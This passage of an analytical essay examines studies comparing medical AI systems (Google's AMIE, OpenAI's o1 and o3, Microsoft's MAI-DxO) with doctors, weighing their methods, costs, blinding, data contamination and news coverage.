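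The same referee complained that specialists, who mostly see people who are really ill, were the wrong judges of general practice. The researchers replied that the specialists had applied the same standard to AMIE and the doctors. But that standard could still favour AMIE if, for example, specialists like long lists of possible diseases.

The trial's blinding was also imperfect. According to the supplement, AMIE's style was noticeably different from the doctors'. Szolovits pointed out that the researchers could have asked the actors to guess which was which.

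### Later tests with actors

Google has since tested AMIE on harder tasks, still with actors. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes a version that also handles images and clinical documents. Another version interviews the patient without giving advice, then sends its proposed diagnosis and plan to a doctor for approval. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulations this version outperformed nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors working under the same restriction.

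In June 2026 Nature published *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, on a trial in which each actor had three text consultations, usually about two days apart, and revealed new information each time. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management*, the trial compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors in 100 scenarios, and AMIE was as good as the doctors, or in some cases better, on treatment and choice of tests. The trial is relevant to the essay's claim about chronic disease, but most of the same objections apply because it again used actors and text chat. Google's researchers now accept the objection about text, writing in Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* that typing discards what a doctor would see and hear.

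### AMIE with real patients

Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE in a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults with urgent care appointments chatted with it up to five days beforehand. It took their history and suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss at the visit. The clinician they were due to see received the transcript. The study had no control group, so it could not show whether AMIE changed the patients' care. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study.

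This study used a different AMIE system from the one in the Nature trial. Google built it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer general-purpose model, and gave it detailed instructions but no extra medical training. Halfway through the study, the researchers switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow.

A doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it for any of four reasons, including distress or a risk of clinical harm, but none had to. Supervisors spoke up three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. This is encouraging, but with no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. At that rate, there would be more than 40 stops across the 1,452 urgent visits the clinic scheduled during the study. The researchers also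 excluded emergencies, pregnancy, mental health complaints and anyone whose primary language was not English, so this study too lacked the kinds of patients who had given AMIE the most trouble in simulation.

Two patients turned out during the chat to have an excluded condition, because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason recorded for their appointment. Real patients often raise a different concern like this, but an actor does so only if the script calls for it.

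Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions reviewed the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments, and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 patients (90 per cent). It was among the first three suggestions for 75 per cent and came first for 56 per cent. These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy, because the diagnosis for 52 of the patients rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test, and many of the clinicians had read AMIE's list before the visit. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower, though not significantly, for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

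Other doctors then compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians', without being told whose were whose. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money, which fits the referee's worry about unnecessary tests. They were better at identifying AMIE than the researchers suggest. They guessed in 84 per cent of cases and were right in 59 per cent of all cases, so about 70 per cent of their guesses were correct, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

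AMIE's clear lead over doctors in the actor trial therefore did not reappear in the clinic. This doesn't disprove the lead, because the clinicians had much more information than AMIE, which worked alone. They could examine the patients and read their medical records, and most also had AMIE's transcript. It is impressive that AMIE came close under those conditions. But with only 98 patients, the study could have missed a real difference in either direction.

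The study provides even less evidence about whether AMIE or clinicians gather information better. Doctors graded AMIE's 98 histories and gave at most four of them an unfavourable mark on any part. But they did not grade the clinicians' conversations with the same patients, so there is no real-world equivalent of the essay's figures of 97 and 50 per cent. The patients were also less satisfied with AMIE than the actors had been in earlier trials, and fewer than half thought AMIE seemed honest or would keep their information confidential.

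Google is now running a larger test, announced in Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, with Included Health, an American health care provider. The test is randomised, so it will have the control group that the Boston study lacked. If the researchers also grade the clinicians' conversations, they could find out whether AMIE's advantage in history-taking holds with real patients.

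## OpenAI's models on written hospital cases

The essay's most striking evidence on diagnosis comes from written cases. According to Medical Economics, the essay reports that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, against 15.9 per cent for 20 internists (specialists in adult medicine) on a subset of 302. But the two percentages come from separate studies, the 302 cases are not a subset of the 377, and the doctors worked from memory. In a fairer comparison, o3 still does much better than those internists, but only about as well as the experts who originally discussed the cases.

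### The case conferences

Since 1923, the journal now called the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) has published case conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. At each one, a doctor describes a real patient's history, examination and first test results. An expert then reasons through the possible causes and names the most likely one. The audience learns the final diagnosis only afterwards, and it usually comes from a biopsy or another decisive test. The description of the patient is about 1,000 words long.

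The NEJM conference cases are hard because the editors favour rare diseases and unusual forms of common ones. Each case has a confirmed answer, which makes them convenient for testing computers. In 1959, Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed judging diagnostic machines on difficult cases. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* that developers have since tried every kind of diagnostic program on the conferences.

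The cases are less useful as a measure of ordinary medicine. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues call them "puzzles" with enough clues for a specialist to solve, and point out that nobody could write such a complete and coherent summary when a patient first walks in.

### Where the doctors' 15.9 per cent comes from

Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) reported the o3 result in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, first released as *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*. They gave o3 the text of 377 conferences published between January 2015 and February 2025 and asked for ten diagnoses in order of likelihood. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, marked the lists, and doctors had checked that its marking was reliable. The correct diagnosis came first in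 60 per cent of cases and was on the list in 84 per cent.

Buckley and colleagues took their baseline for doctors from McDuff and colleagues at Google instead of testing doctors themselves. McDuff and colleagues had studied whether an LLM could help doctors with such cases. Twenty American internists, with a median of nine years' experience, each read about 30 cases and listed three to ten diagnoses without looking anything up. They put the right diagnosis first 15.9 per cent of the time. Some then tried again with internet search and their usual reference works, and put it first 24.3 per cent of the time.

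Buckley and colleagues compared o3 with the higher figure, for doctors who could search, while the essay used the lower one. The lower figure is defensible because o3 could not search either. But doctors can look things up in practice, and a comparison meant to show who gives better care should allow it. The gap is then about 36 percentage points instead of 44, which is still very large.

The cases also differ, because more than 50 of the doctors' cases date from 2013 and 2014, before o3's set begins. At least 130 of o3's cases were therefore not among the doctors'. This probably matters little unless the conferences became much easier. The doctors should also have had an advantage because they had the scans and tables that went with each case, while o3 had only the text.

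A bigger problem is that the doctors were internists, and only 159 of the 302 cases were in internal medicine. The rest included 42 in neurology and 33 in paediatrics, and a hospital would not normally leave an internist to diagnose a sick child alone. The experts who discussed the cases at the conference better show what specialists can do. When Buckley and colleagues compared o3 with those experts on 5,673 cases going back to 1923, the two were about level in every decade after the 1960s. For the 2000s and 2010s, o3 scored 87 per cent and the experts 86. The 87 per cent is so far above 60 that it presumably includes cases where the correct diagnosis was anywhere on o3's list, which favours o3 if the expert had to settle on one.

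So on these cases o3 outperforms internists and rivals experts. That would still be valuable, since most patients with a rare disease never meet such an expert. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, solved 44 per cent of the conferences, compared with 84 per cent for o3 by the same count. This supports the essay's premise that models are improving fast, but o3's score leaves little room for the next models to show improvement on the same test.

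### o1-preview on five sets of written cases

In a study published in Science in April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues tested an earlier reasoning model more broadly. They gave five sets of written cases to o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, and then gave the records of real emergency patients to the finished version, o1. Peter Brodeur was also first author of the study of AMIE with real patients.

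The first set was 143 NEJM conferences, from a series that Microsoft has also used to test its own system. OpenAI's o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis for 78 per cent of them and ranked it first for 52 per cent. Brodeur and colleagues could compare the model with doctors on 101 of the cases, and it did better, but the doctors were the same 20 internists that McDuff and colleagues had recruited.

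A model could get full marks even if it listed the right diagnosis below a wrong one. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study, describes a patient infected with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals or fish. o1-preview listed anthrax first and the right infection third, and scored five out of five.

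Three of the other sets produced these results. The doctors could use their normal reference sources on the treatment cases and the unpublished ones.

| Cases | What the graders scored | o1-preview | Doctors | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 teaching cases, each in four stages | Perfect write-ups of the reasoning | 78 of 80 | Senior doctors 28 of 80, trainees 16 of 72 | Yes |
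| 18 of the same cases, first stage only | Share of dangerous diagnoses listed | Median 92% | Similar | No |
| 5 treatment cases | Points for the next steps | Median 89% | Median 34% | Yes |
| 6 unpublished cases | Points for diagnosis and reasoning | Median 97% | Median 74% | No |

The lead on the treatment cases is very large, though it comes from just five cases. On those cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored no better than GPT-4 alone.

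In the remaining set, o1-preview estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test, and Brodeur and colleagues compared its estimates with those of 553 clinicians. In one case, the true chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram was between 3 and 9 per cent. The clinicians' median estimate was 50 per cent and o1-preview's was 2.8 per cent. But in a case of suspected urinary infection, where the true chance after a positive test was at most 8.3 per cent, o1-preview's median estimate was 90 per cent and the clinicians' was 80 per cent. The model seems to have learned a mistake that is common among clinicians.

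In all five sets, the doctors' scores came from earlier studies, and the graders marked only o1-preview's answers. They therefore knew they were marking a machine's answers, so Whyte's complaint about blinding applies here. Lenient marking could explain a few points, but hardly a gap of more than 40 points on the treatment cases.

### Whether the models had seen the answers

An LLM's training data may include published cases and their solutions. A model trained on a case can reproduce the diagnosis without working it out. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so outsiders can only look for indirect signs that a case was included.

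One check is to compare cases from before and after the model's training data ends, which for o1-preview was October 2023. Brodeur and colleagues report that o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8 per cent of the earlier conferences and 73.5 per cent of the later ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But judging by the percentages, only 34 cases were later, so this check could well have missed a real drop of 15 points. Buckley and colleagues also found similar performance on newer cases.

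McDuff and colleagues at Google searched their own model's training data for 512-character passages that matched a case, and found matches for 51 of the 302 cases. The model was no worse at ranking the correct diagnosis first when they limited the test to cases without a match.

Memory may therefore have raised o1-preview's score, but it probably does not explain the model's lead over the internists. Even on the later conferences, its list contained the right diagnosis 74 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the internists after they had searched.

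The six unpublished cases are a cleaner test because researchers have kept them private since a 1994 study of diagnostic computers, so that no program could learn them. After statistical modelling, o1-preview scored about 20 points higher than doctors with their usual resources, with a plausible range from 0.4 points lower to 41 points higher. Whatcott, a consultant, complains in *The AI-Beats-Doctors Study Didn't Measure ER Medicine* (Whatcott, 2026) that news reports skipped this result.

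He is right that they should have mentioned it. But with only six cases, a statistically insignificant result is weak evidence that the advantage disappears once a model cannot have seen the answers. The best estimate is still a large lead. The result does conflict with the Science paper's abstract, where Brodeur and colleagues write that the model outperformed doctors "in all experiments". They are more careful later in the paper, listing the unpublished cases and the dangerous diagnoses among the areas where o1-preview did not clearly improve on earlier models.

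### Seventy-six emergency patients

For the last experiment, Brodeur and colleagues randomly chose 80 real patients from a two-week period at the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The hospital had later admitted all of them to a general ward or intensive care. The final analysis covers 76 of the patients. They describe the method most fully in the preprint.

They divided each patient's record into three stages:

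- **Triage.** A nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor. The record held the patient's age, sex and main complaint, how they had arrived, their first vital signs, and the nurse's note, urgency score and presumptive diagnosis.
- **Emergency doctor.** This stage added the doctor's history, examination and reasoning, with blood results and reports of any scans.
- **Admission.** This stage added the notes of the team that took over the patient, including its own assessment and plan.

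At each stage, two attending internists (fully qualified senior doctors), o1 and the older model GPT-4o received the same text and listed up to five diagnoses. Two other internists, Zahir Kanjee and Adam Rodman, who co-wrote the study, graded the lists after reading each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, to settle the true diagnosis.

To hide where each list came from, the researchers reduced it to the names of the diagnoses and had another LLM spell out the abbreviations. An emergency doctor compared 100 of the results with the originals and found one error. The graders also had to guess whether an AI had written each list. Brodeur and colleagues report that one grader answered "can't tell" for 84 per cent of lists and the other for 94 per cent, and they call the blinding successful. That is broadly fair, but the first grader correctly identified the source of 15 per cent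 of all lists, so nearly all of that grader's guesses were right and some lists must have been recognisable.

The table gives the share of patients for whom the list included the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

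The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages. At triage, o1 got nine more cases right than the better physician, who got four more right than the other. The comparison included only two doctors, so the result depends a good deal on which two they were, and a third might have matched o1.

This experiment partly avoids both of Whyte's objections, since it was blinded and used real patients' records. But it was retrospective, so it could not show whether any patient would have done better.

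### What the emergency result can support

Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, published the most useful criticism, *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, in her newsletter, You Can Know Things. She first objects that the study included no emergency doctors, who have far more practice than internists at making diagnoses from very little information. She notes that o1 led at the two stages that emergency doctors normally handle but had no clear lead at admission, which is internists' usual work. This is a good reason to doubt that o1 would have beaten emergency doctors by as much, or at all. However, o1 may have had no clear lead at admission because by then the notes often make the diagnosis plain and everyone scores well.

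Panthagani's main complaint concerns triage, where an emergency doctor's first job is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them. If a patient has chest pain, the doctor will fill a list of five possible diagnoses with heart attacks and other dangerous causes, even if heartburn is more likely. If the cause turns out to be heartburn, the study's scoring would count that list as a failure, although the doctor did the right thing. She would rather know how often AI misses deadly conditions.

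Her point applies to triage in general more than to these 76 patients. They were all ill enough for the hospital to admit them, so few can have had anything as harmless as heartburn. Because the study included only admitted patients, it also didn't test how o1 would handle the many people whom an emergency department can safely send home.

The result closest to the measure she wants comes from the teaching cases, where o1-preview had no significant advantage over senior doctors or trainees in identifying dangerous diagnoses. It listed a median of 92 per cent of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, but in a quarter of the cases it listed no more than 62 per cent. A hospital would want much better evidence than 18 teaching cases before relying on either the model or the comparison.

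Brodeur and colleagues concede much of this. They write that emergency decisions often depend on urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next, and they call the experiment a "proof of concept".

### Notes that somebody else took

Panthagani also points out that o1 did not interview patients, examine them, or choose their tests. Nurses and doctors had done that and written down what they thought mattered. At triage, o1 even had the nurse's guess at the diagnosis.

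This does not make the comparison unfair to the two physicians, who had the same notes. Whatcott argues, however, that reading text at a desk suits an LLM better than a doctor who is used to seeing the patient. The reliance on notes matters more for the essay's claim about autonomous AI, which would have no such notes. Google's AMIE could interview actors itself, but nobody has combined the two tests by having one system question emergency patients and then diagnose them.

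Buckley and colleagues provide some evidence of how much a model depends on the text it is given. When they gave o3 only the opening event of each NEJM conference, its list included the right diagnosis in just 27 per cent of cases. They also tested a newer system, built on GPT-5.4, on referral letters for 72 patients with undiagnosed diseases. For 46 of them, it named the specific disease or gene that specialists later confirmed or suspected. But some of the letters already mentioned that diagnosis. Among 26 that did not, the system named it in eight. That is still remarkable, given that these patients had already been investigated extensively without a diagnosis.

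Rodman replied in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". Nobody rewrote the records for the test, which does make it more realistic than any vignette. But even a messy record exists because trained people questioned and examined the patient. According to Whatcott, Rodman also doubted that the result would hold for a patient who had spent a month in hospital.

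His co-author Brodeur is also cautious. He told eWeek, in *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, that a model might get the top diagnosis right and still suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient. His data include examples. Graders judged that o1-preview chose the correct next test in 87.5 per cent of the NEJM conferences, but a long list of tests could earn full marks. For a patient whose kidneys were losing phosphate, the plan was graded completely correct even though it included a whole-body MRI scan and genetic tests. For another patient, o1-preview proposed 20 investigations but left out the one the patient needed, a blood test for ammonia.

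### The headlines and their corrections

The preprint's title called the model's performance "superhuman", but the word was dropped from the title when Science published the study. Many news outlets went further than the researchers. The American broadcaster NPR ran a headline claiming that AI had outperformed emergency doctors, and a day later added a correction explaining that the doctors were internists (Stone, 2026). According to Panthagani, TechCrunch changed its headline and added some of her comments. The new headline is "In Harvard study, AI offered more accurate emergency room diagnoses than two human doctors".

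Whatcott points out that the Guardian's headline described a "Harvard trial of emergency triage diagnoses". The study was not an experiment on patients' care, though Brodeur and colleagues recommend running trials of that kind. Whatcott's article, published a week after NPR's correction, still calls the two internists emergency room physicians.

The researchers were concerned that others would cite their study as a reason to replace doctors, according to SAN's *AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests*. In November 2026, Newsweek's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* reported that o1-preview had shown it could "handle emergency-room triage scenarios" (Tanner, 2026). But the model that diagnosed the emergency patients was o1, and neither version had decided which patient a doctor should see first.

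## Microsoft's system in simulated cases with tests to order

When researchers gave OpenAI's models written cases, doctors had already chosen the tests. Microsoft built a simulation in which a doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to ask for everything else. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reported that Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO (the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator), got about four times as many diagnoses right as a group of doctors and spent less on tests. The JAMA essay bases its claim about choosing tests on this result. The lead in accuracy remained in a fairer comparison in 2026, but a Stanford study has since found that LLMs recommend much more expensive care than doctors do at ordinary visits.

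### How the simulation works

Nori and colleagues turned 304 NEJM case conferences, published between 2017 and 2025, into interactive cases. An LLM called the Gatekeeper holds the full text of each case, including the answer. The player can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. The Gatekeeper releases only the findings the player requests and rejects vague orders, so a player who wants a blood count has to order it by name instead of asking for "blood work".

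Players often order tests that the published case doesn't mention. At first the Gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but this showed players that they had departed from what the real doctors did. Nori and colleagues therefore had the Gatekeeper invent a plausible result that fits the rest of the case. A panel of doctors checked 508 of its replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

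A visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions until the player orders a test. Software prices each test by matching it to a billing code and looking up the code in a large American health system's 2023 price list. When the player commits to a diagnosis, another LLM, the Judge, scores it from 1 to 5 against the published one. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same.

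MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one existing LLM play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and revises it after each finding. Another picks up to three tests that would best tell those diseases apart. A "Dr. Challenger" argues against the leading diagnosis, a "Dr. Stewardship" looks for cheaper tests and can veto tests that are poor value, and the last doctor checks the orders and the reasoning for mistakes. The panel then asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, commits to a diagnosis. In a budgeted version, the panel also sees the estimated price of each test and can cancel the order.

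### One case from start to finish

Nori and colleagues ran MAI-DxO on the case of a 63-year-old woman on June 26, 2025, the day NEJM published it, so the underlying model could not have learned the answer in training. The opening summary included only breathlessness, swelling, and thickened soft tissue around her heart and blood vessels, in her chest and at the back of her abdomen.

MAI-DxO began with 15 questions in three batches. The answers showed that she had been breathless for two months and was also thirsty and passing a lot of urine. She was taking desmopressin, and when MAI-DxO asked why, the Gatekeeper replied that she had diabetes insipidus, a hormone disorder that makes the body lose water. MAI-DxO also asked whether she had already had any scans, and the Gatekeeper gave it the findings of two CT scans and an MRI at no cost beyond the visit.

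The panel now ranked IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that can scar several organs, as the most likely diagnosis. Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare condition in which abnormal immune cells build up in the tissues, was second, and lymphoma was third. MAI-DxO ordered a blood test for IgG4 and some routine blood work, all cheap. The IgG4 level was normal, so Erdheim-Chester moved to the top. MAI-DxO then ordered a biopsy of tissue beside a kidney, a test of that tissue for a particular mutation, and X-rays of both legs. All three results pointed to Erdheim-Chester disease. MAI-DxO gave that diagnosis, which was correct, and repeated it when the program asked whether it was sure.

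The mutation was in the published case, but the Gatekeeper had to make up the normal IgG4 level, the biopsy's appearance under the microscope and the leg X-ray results. Real biopsies can miss the diseased tissue or come back inconclusive. Because the Gatekeeper has the correct diagnosis and makes up results to fit it, the last steps may be easier than they would be in a hospital, for doctors as well as for AI.

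Players in the simulation can also order the decisive test, whose result the written conferences leave out. This may be why o3, used without MAI-DxO and giving a single answer, was right in 78.6 per cent of these cases, compared with 60 per cent in the study by Buckley and colleagues. The two studies also used somewhat different cases and marking.

### The 2025 result

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The doctors typed their questions and orders to the same Gatekeeper, on the 56 most recent cases, which the developers had set aside until they had finished designing MAI-DxO. They had no time limit, but Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as possible. The doctors averaged just under 12 minutes and about seven questions and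 seven tests per case, and made 764 diagnoses in all.

All the versions of MAI-DxO in this table ran on o3.

| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

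The budgeted version was four times as accurate as the doctors and cost 19.1 per cent less, but the AI figures are averages over all 304 cases and the doctors' are for 56. On those 56, MAI-DxO without a budget was 83.9 per cent accurate, slightly above its average for all the cases, and its cost was 7 per cent higher, at $5,084. If the budgeted version's cost also rose by 7 per cent, it would be about 13 per cent cheaper than the doctors.

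Some coverage mixed up the versions. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reported that MAI-DxO solved 85 per cent of the cases and that Microsoft claimed it was much cheaper than doctors. The version that reached 85 per cent cost more than twice as much as the doctors.

Most of the lead in accuracy comes from o3 itself, since the improvement from adding the unbudgeted panel was not statistically significant. With o3, the panel mainly saved money. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected that an antibiotic had poisoned him, ordered a brain MRI and a recording of his brain waves, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked whether he had drunk hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, confirmed the answer with a blood test, and reached the correct diagnosis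 for $795.

The Judge might have favoured MAI-DxO's answers, because both used o3. Doctors at Microsoft independently marked 56 of MAI-DxO's answers and 56 of the human doctors' answers. They disagreed with the Judge on five, and thought it had been too strict on four of those. Nori and colleagues do not say whether these doctors knew which answers came from the AI. Even so, biased marking could hardly account for a gap of 60 percentage points.

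### Doctors without colleagues, books or the internet

The main objection to the 2025 result is that the doctors worked alone and from memory. Nori and colleagues barred them from search engines, LLMs and other online sources because the NEJM cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. But a doctor who is baffled by a patient normally looks things up, asks a colleague or refers the patient to a specialist.

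Nori and colleagues concede this, and also ask whether an AI should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital's team of generalists and specialists. The right comparison depends on whom the AI would replace. In a remote clinic with one general practitioner, the comparison with a single generalist is about right, although even there the doctor would have reference books. In a teaching hospital, a patient with suspected Erdheim-Chester disease would soon see several specialists, and the 2025 study contains no estimate of how well those specialists would do.

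The doctors may also have had less information about costs. The budgeted version of MAI-DxO could see the estimated price of an order before placing it, but Nori and colleagues don't mention giving the doctors such estimates. Doctors who knew the prices might have spent less.

### The version published in Science

Science published a new version of the study on October 22, and Microsoft AI announced it the same day in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). This time some doctors could use textbooks and search the internet. According to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), MAI-DxO was right in 83 per cent of the NEJM cases. Generalist doctors were right in 22 per cent without references and 36 per cent with them.

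This largely answers the objection about books and the internet. References helped the doctors more than they had helped the internists in Google's study, but they closed only 14 points of a 61-point gap. References do not replace a colleague who has seen the disease before. IT之家 points out that specialists or teams from several disciplines normally handle such cases, and that the new study did not include them either. The comparison by Buckley and colleagues suggests that specialists would do far better than 36 per cent on NEJM conferences.

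The new version also responds to the complaint that the NEJM cases are too exotic by adding more typical ones from MIMIC-IV-ED, a collection of anonymised emergency department records. On these, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent. The two internists in the study by Brodeur and colleagues did only slightly better than these doctors from triage notes, even though they could list five diagnoses, so a score under half is less surprising than it may seem for common complaints.

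MAI-DxO did about equally well on both sets of cases, while the doctors did better on the emergency cases, so its lead was 14 points smaller there. The lead might be smaller still in general practice, where most complaints are mild. 박 describes the records as data on emergency admissions, which suggests that the set leaves out many patients whom the emergency department sent home. Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain in *SDBench*, the benchmark's website, that these cases resemble discharge summaries, which hospital staff write after they know how the patient's stay turned out.

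The newer study is still a simulation. It did not establish whether patients would be any healthier, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The Gatekeeper also does not behave much like a patient. In the 2025 transcript, it replied in clinical terms such as "orthopnea" (breathlessness when lying flat), and Nori and colleagues call it an "oracle". Wachter's doubt about getting the facts therefore applies more to MAI-DxO than to AMIE, which at least had to question actors.

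One of the new cases shows what the panel adds to a stronger model, GPT-5. A feature on the Chinese site DoNews describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with the patient's past gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, suspected scurvy and confirmed it by measuring vitamin C. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a similar weakness in LLMs generally, from a Harvard study in which they were good at final diagnoses but worse at listing the possibilities. That weakness matters more when the model has to choose the tests, because it will not order a test for a disease missing from its list.

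The models still contribute most of the accuracy. Yesil (2026) reaches this conclusion in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, a short commentary by a physician, and IT之家 reads the study's data the same way. MAI-DxO worked best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are newer than o3, but its score of 83 per cent is about the same as its score with o3 in 2025. The essay predicts that AI's lead will grow. These two scores give little sign of that on this test, though they may not cover the same cases or settings. MAI-DxO may be close to the highest score that the cases and the marking allow.

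Microsoft has released the code and the emergency cases to other researchers, who can now check the results and test rival systems. 박 reports that it has also begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The same hospital hosted the AMIE study, treated the emergency patients in the study by Brodeur and colleagues, and supplied the MIMIC records. Much of the evidence from real patients and their records therefore comes from one teaching hospital, and systems that do well there may do worse elsewhere.

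### What AI's recommendations cost at ordinary visits

Microsoft also reports lower costs in the new version, but accounts differ on what those costs were compared with. IT之家 writes that MAI-DxO cost a half to a third as much as the doctors, while 박 writes that the saving was relative to existing systems. In either case, the claim concerns simulated patients who had a condition to diagnose.

Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) compared costs on 200 real outpatient and emergency visits. The researchers gave 24 AI systems the patient's presenting information from each visit's anonymised notes and asked for a treatment plan. They then priced every test and referral in the AI plans and the treating doctor's actual plan at 2026 Medicare rates. The AI plans averaged $314 per visit, 3.2 times the doctors' average of $97. Extra tests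 and extra referrals contributed about equally to the difference. The AI systems also recommended nearly twice as many new medicines.

The doctor ordered no tests in two-thirds of the visits, but every AI system recommended some in those visits, often a standard panel. Systems built for medicine did not hold back on tests any more than general chatbots did. Telling the systems to consider costs narrowed the gap between them and the doctors but did not close it.

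The study measured what the plans would cost but did not measure whether they would help patients. Some of the extra tests might have found a disease that the doctor missed, but testing healthy people also produces false alarms, which lead to more tests. Dvir Aran, the lead author, calls the AI plans "suggestions, not plans of care" and thinks a clinician has to decide what the patient needs. His view is an argument for hybrid care. The essay's authors could not have considered the study, because Stanford announced it in November.

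### Why both cost results can be right

The studies differ most in their patients. Everyone in Microsoft's 2025 cases was ill, usually with something obscure, and the doctors ordered about seven tests per case, so a system that chose better tests had plenty of room to save money. When a doctor orders no tests, an AI can't spend less on them. MAI-DxO never had to recognise that a patient in the 2025 cases needed no tests, and Nori and colleagues say they could not measure how often it would diagnose disease in healthy people.

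The AI systems also differed in whether they could order tests in stages. MAI-DxO could ask a free question, wait for the answer, and order an expensive test only if a cheap one had left the diagnosis open. The Stanford systems wrote a single plan from the notes, so they had to ask at once for anything that might be useful. In the Erdheim-Chester case, a single plan might have included the biopsy and the leg X-rays from the start, even if the IgG4 test would have made them unnecessary.

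Microsoft's figures agree with Stanford's when the model has no panel or budget. On its own, o3 cost 2.6 times as much per case as the doctors, even though it could order tests in stages. GPT-4o alone cost slightly less than the doctors, so not every LLM leads to high spending, but it was much less accurate than o3. The 19.1 per cent saving came from one carefully designed system on hard cases, so it is weak evidence of what a hospital would spend if it simply installed a chatbot.

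Whether a system saves money overall depends on its mix of patients. Suppose it saved $567 on every hard case, as the budgeted MAI-DxO did, and added $217 to the cost of every ordinary visit, as the AI plans did at Stanford. By a rough calculation, it would save money overall only if more than about 28 per cent of its patients were hard cases, and the share in general practice is far lower. The true threshold could be quite different, because the two studies used different price lists and MAI-DxO might add much less than $217 at an ordinary visit. Researchers could measure how much it adds by running the budgeted version on Stanford's 200 visits.

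Even a system that keeps testing costs down might not lower overall spending, because doctors and hospitals in the United States often earn more when they provide more services. A hospital that earns money from each scan has little reason to turn on the system's budget limit. Kocher, Zhao and Duffy argue in NEJM Catalyst that under this kind of payment, AI will probably raise total health spending in the short to medium term, even as it improves access and quality.

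## The Oxford study of lay people using chatbots

In Microsoft's simulation, a program answered every question accurately and often in clinical language. Researchers at the University of Oxford instead had members of the public consult chatbots. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that three LLMs nearly always named a relevant condition when they received a full written description of the patient. People who used the same LLMs named one only about a third of the time, and did worse than people who had no LLM.

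This is probably the February study that Whyte said contradicts the JAMA essay, since the month and the finding match. Landymore calls that study a Nature article but does not give its title. Bean and colleagues published theirs on February 9 in Nature Medicine, a sister journal of Nature.

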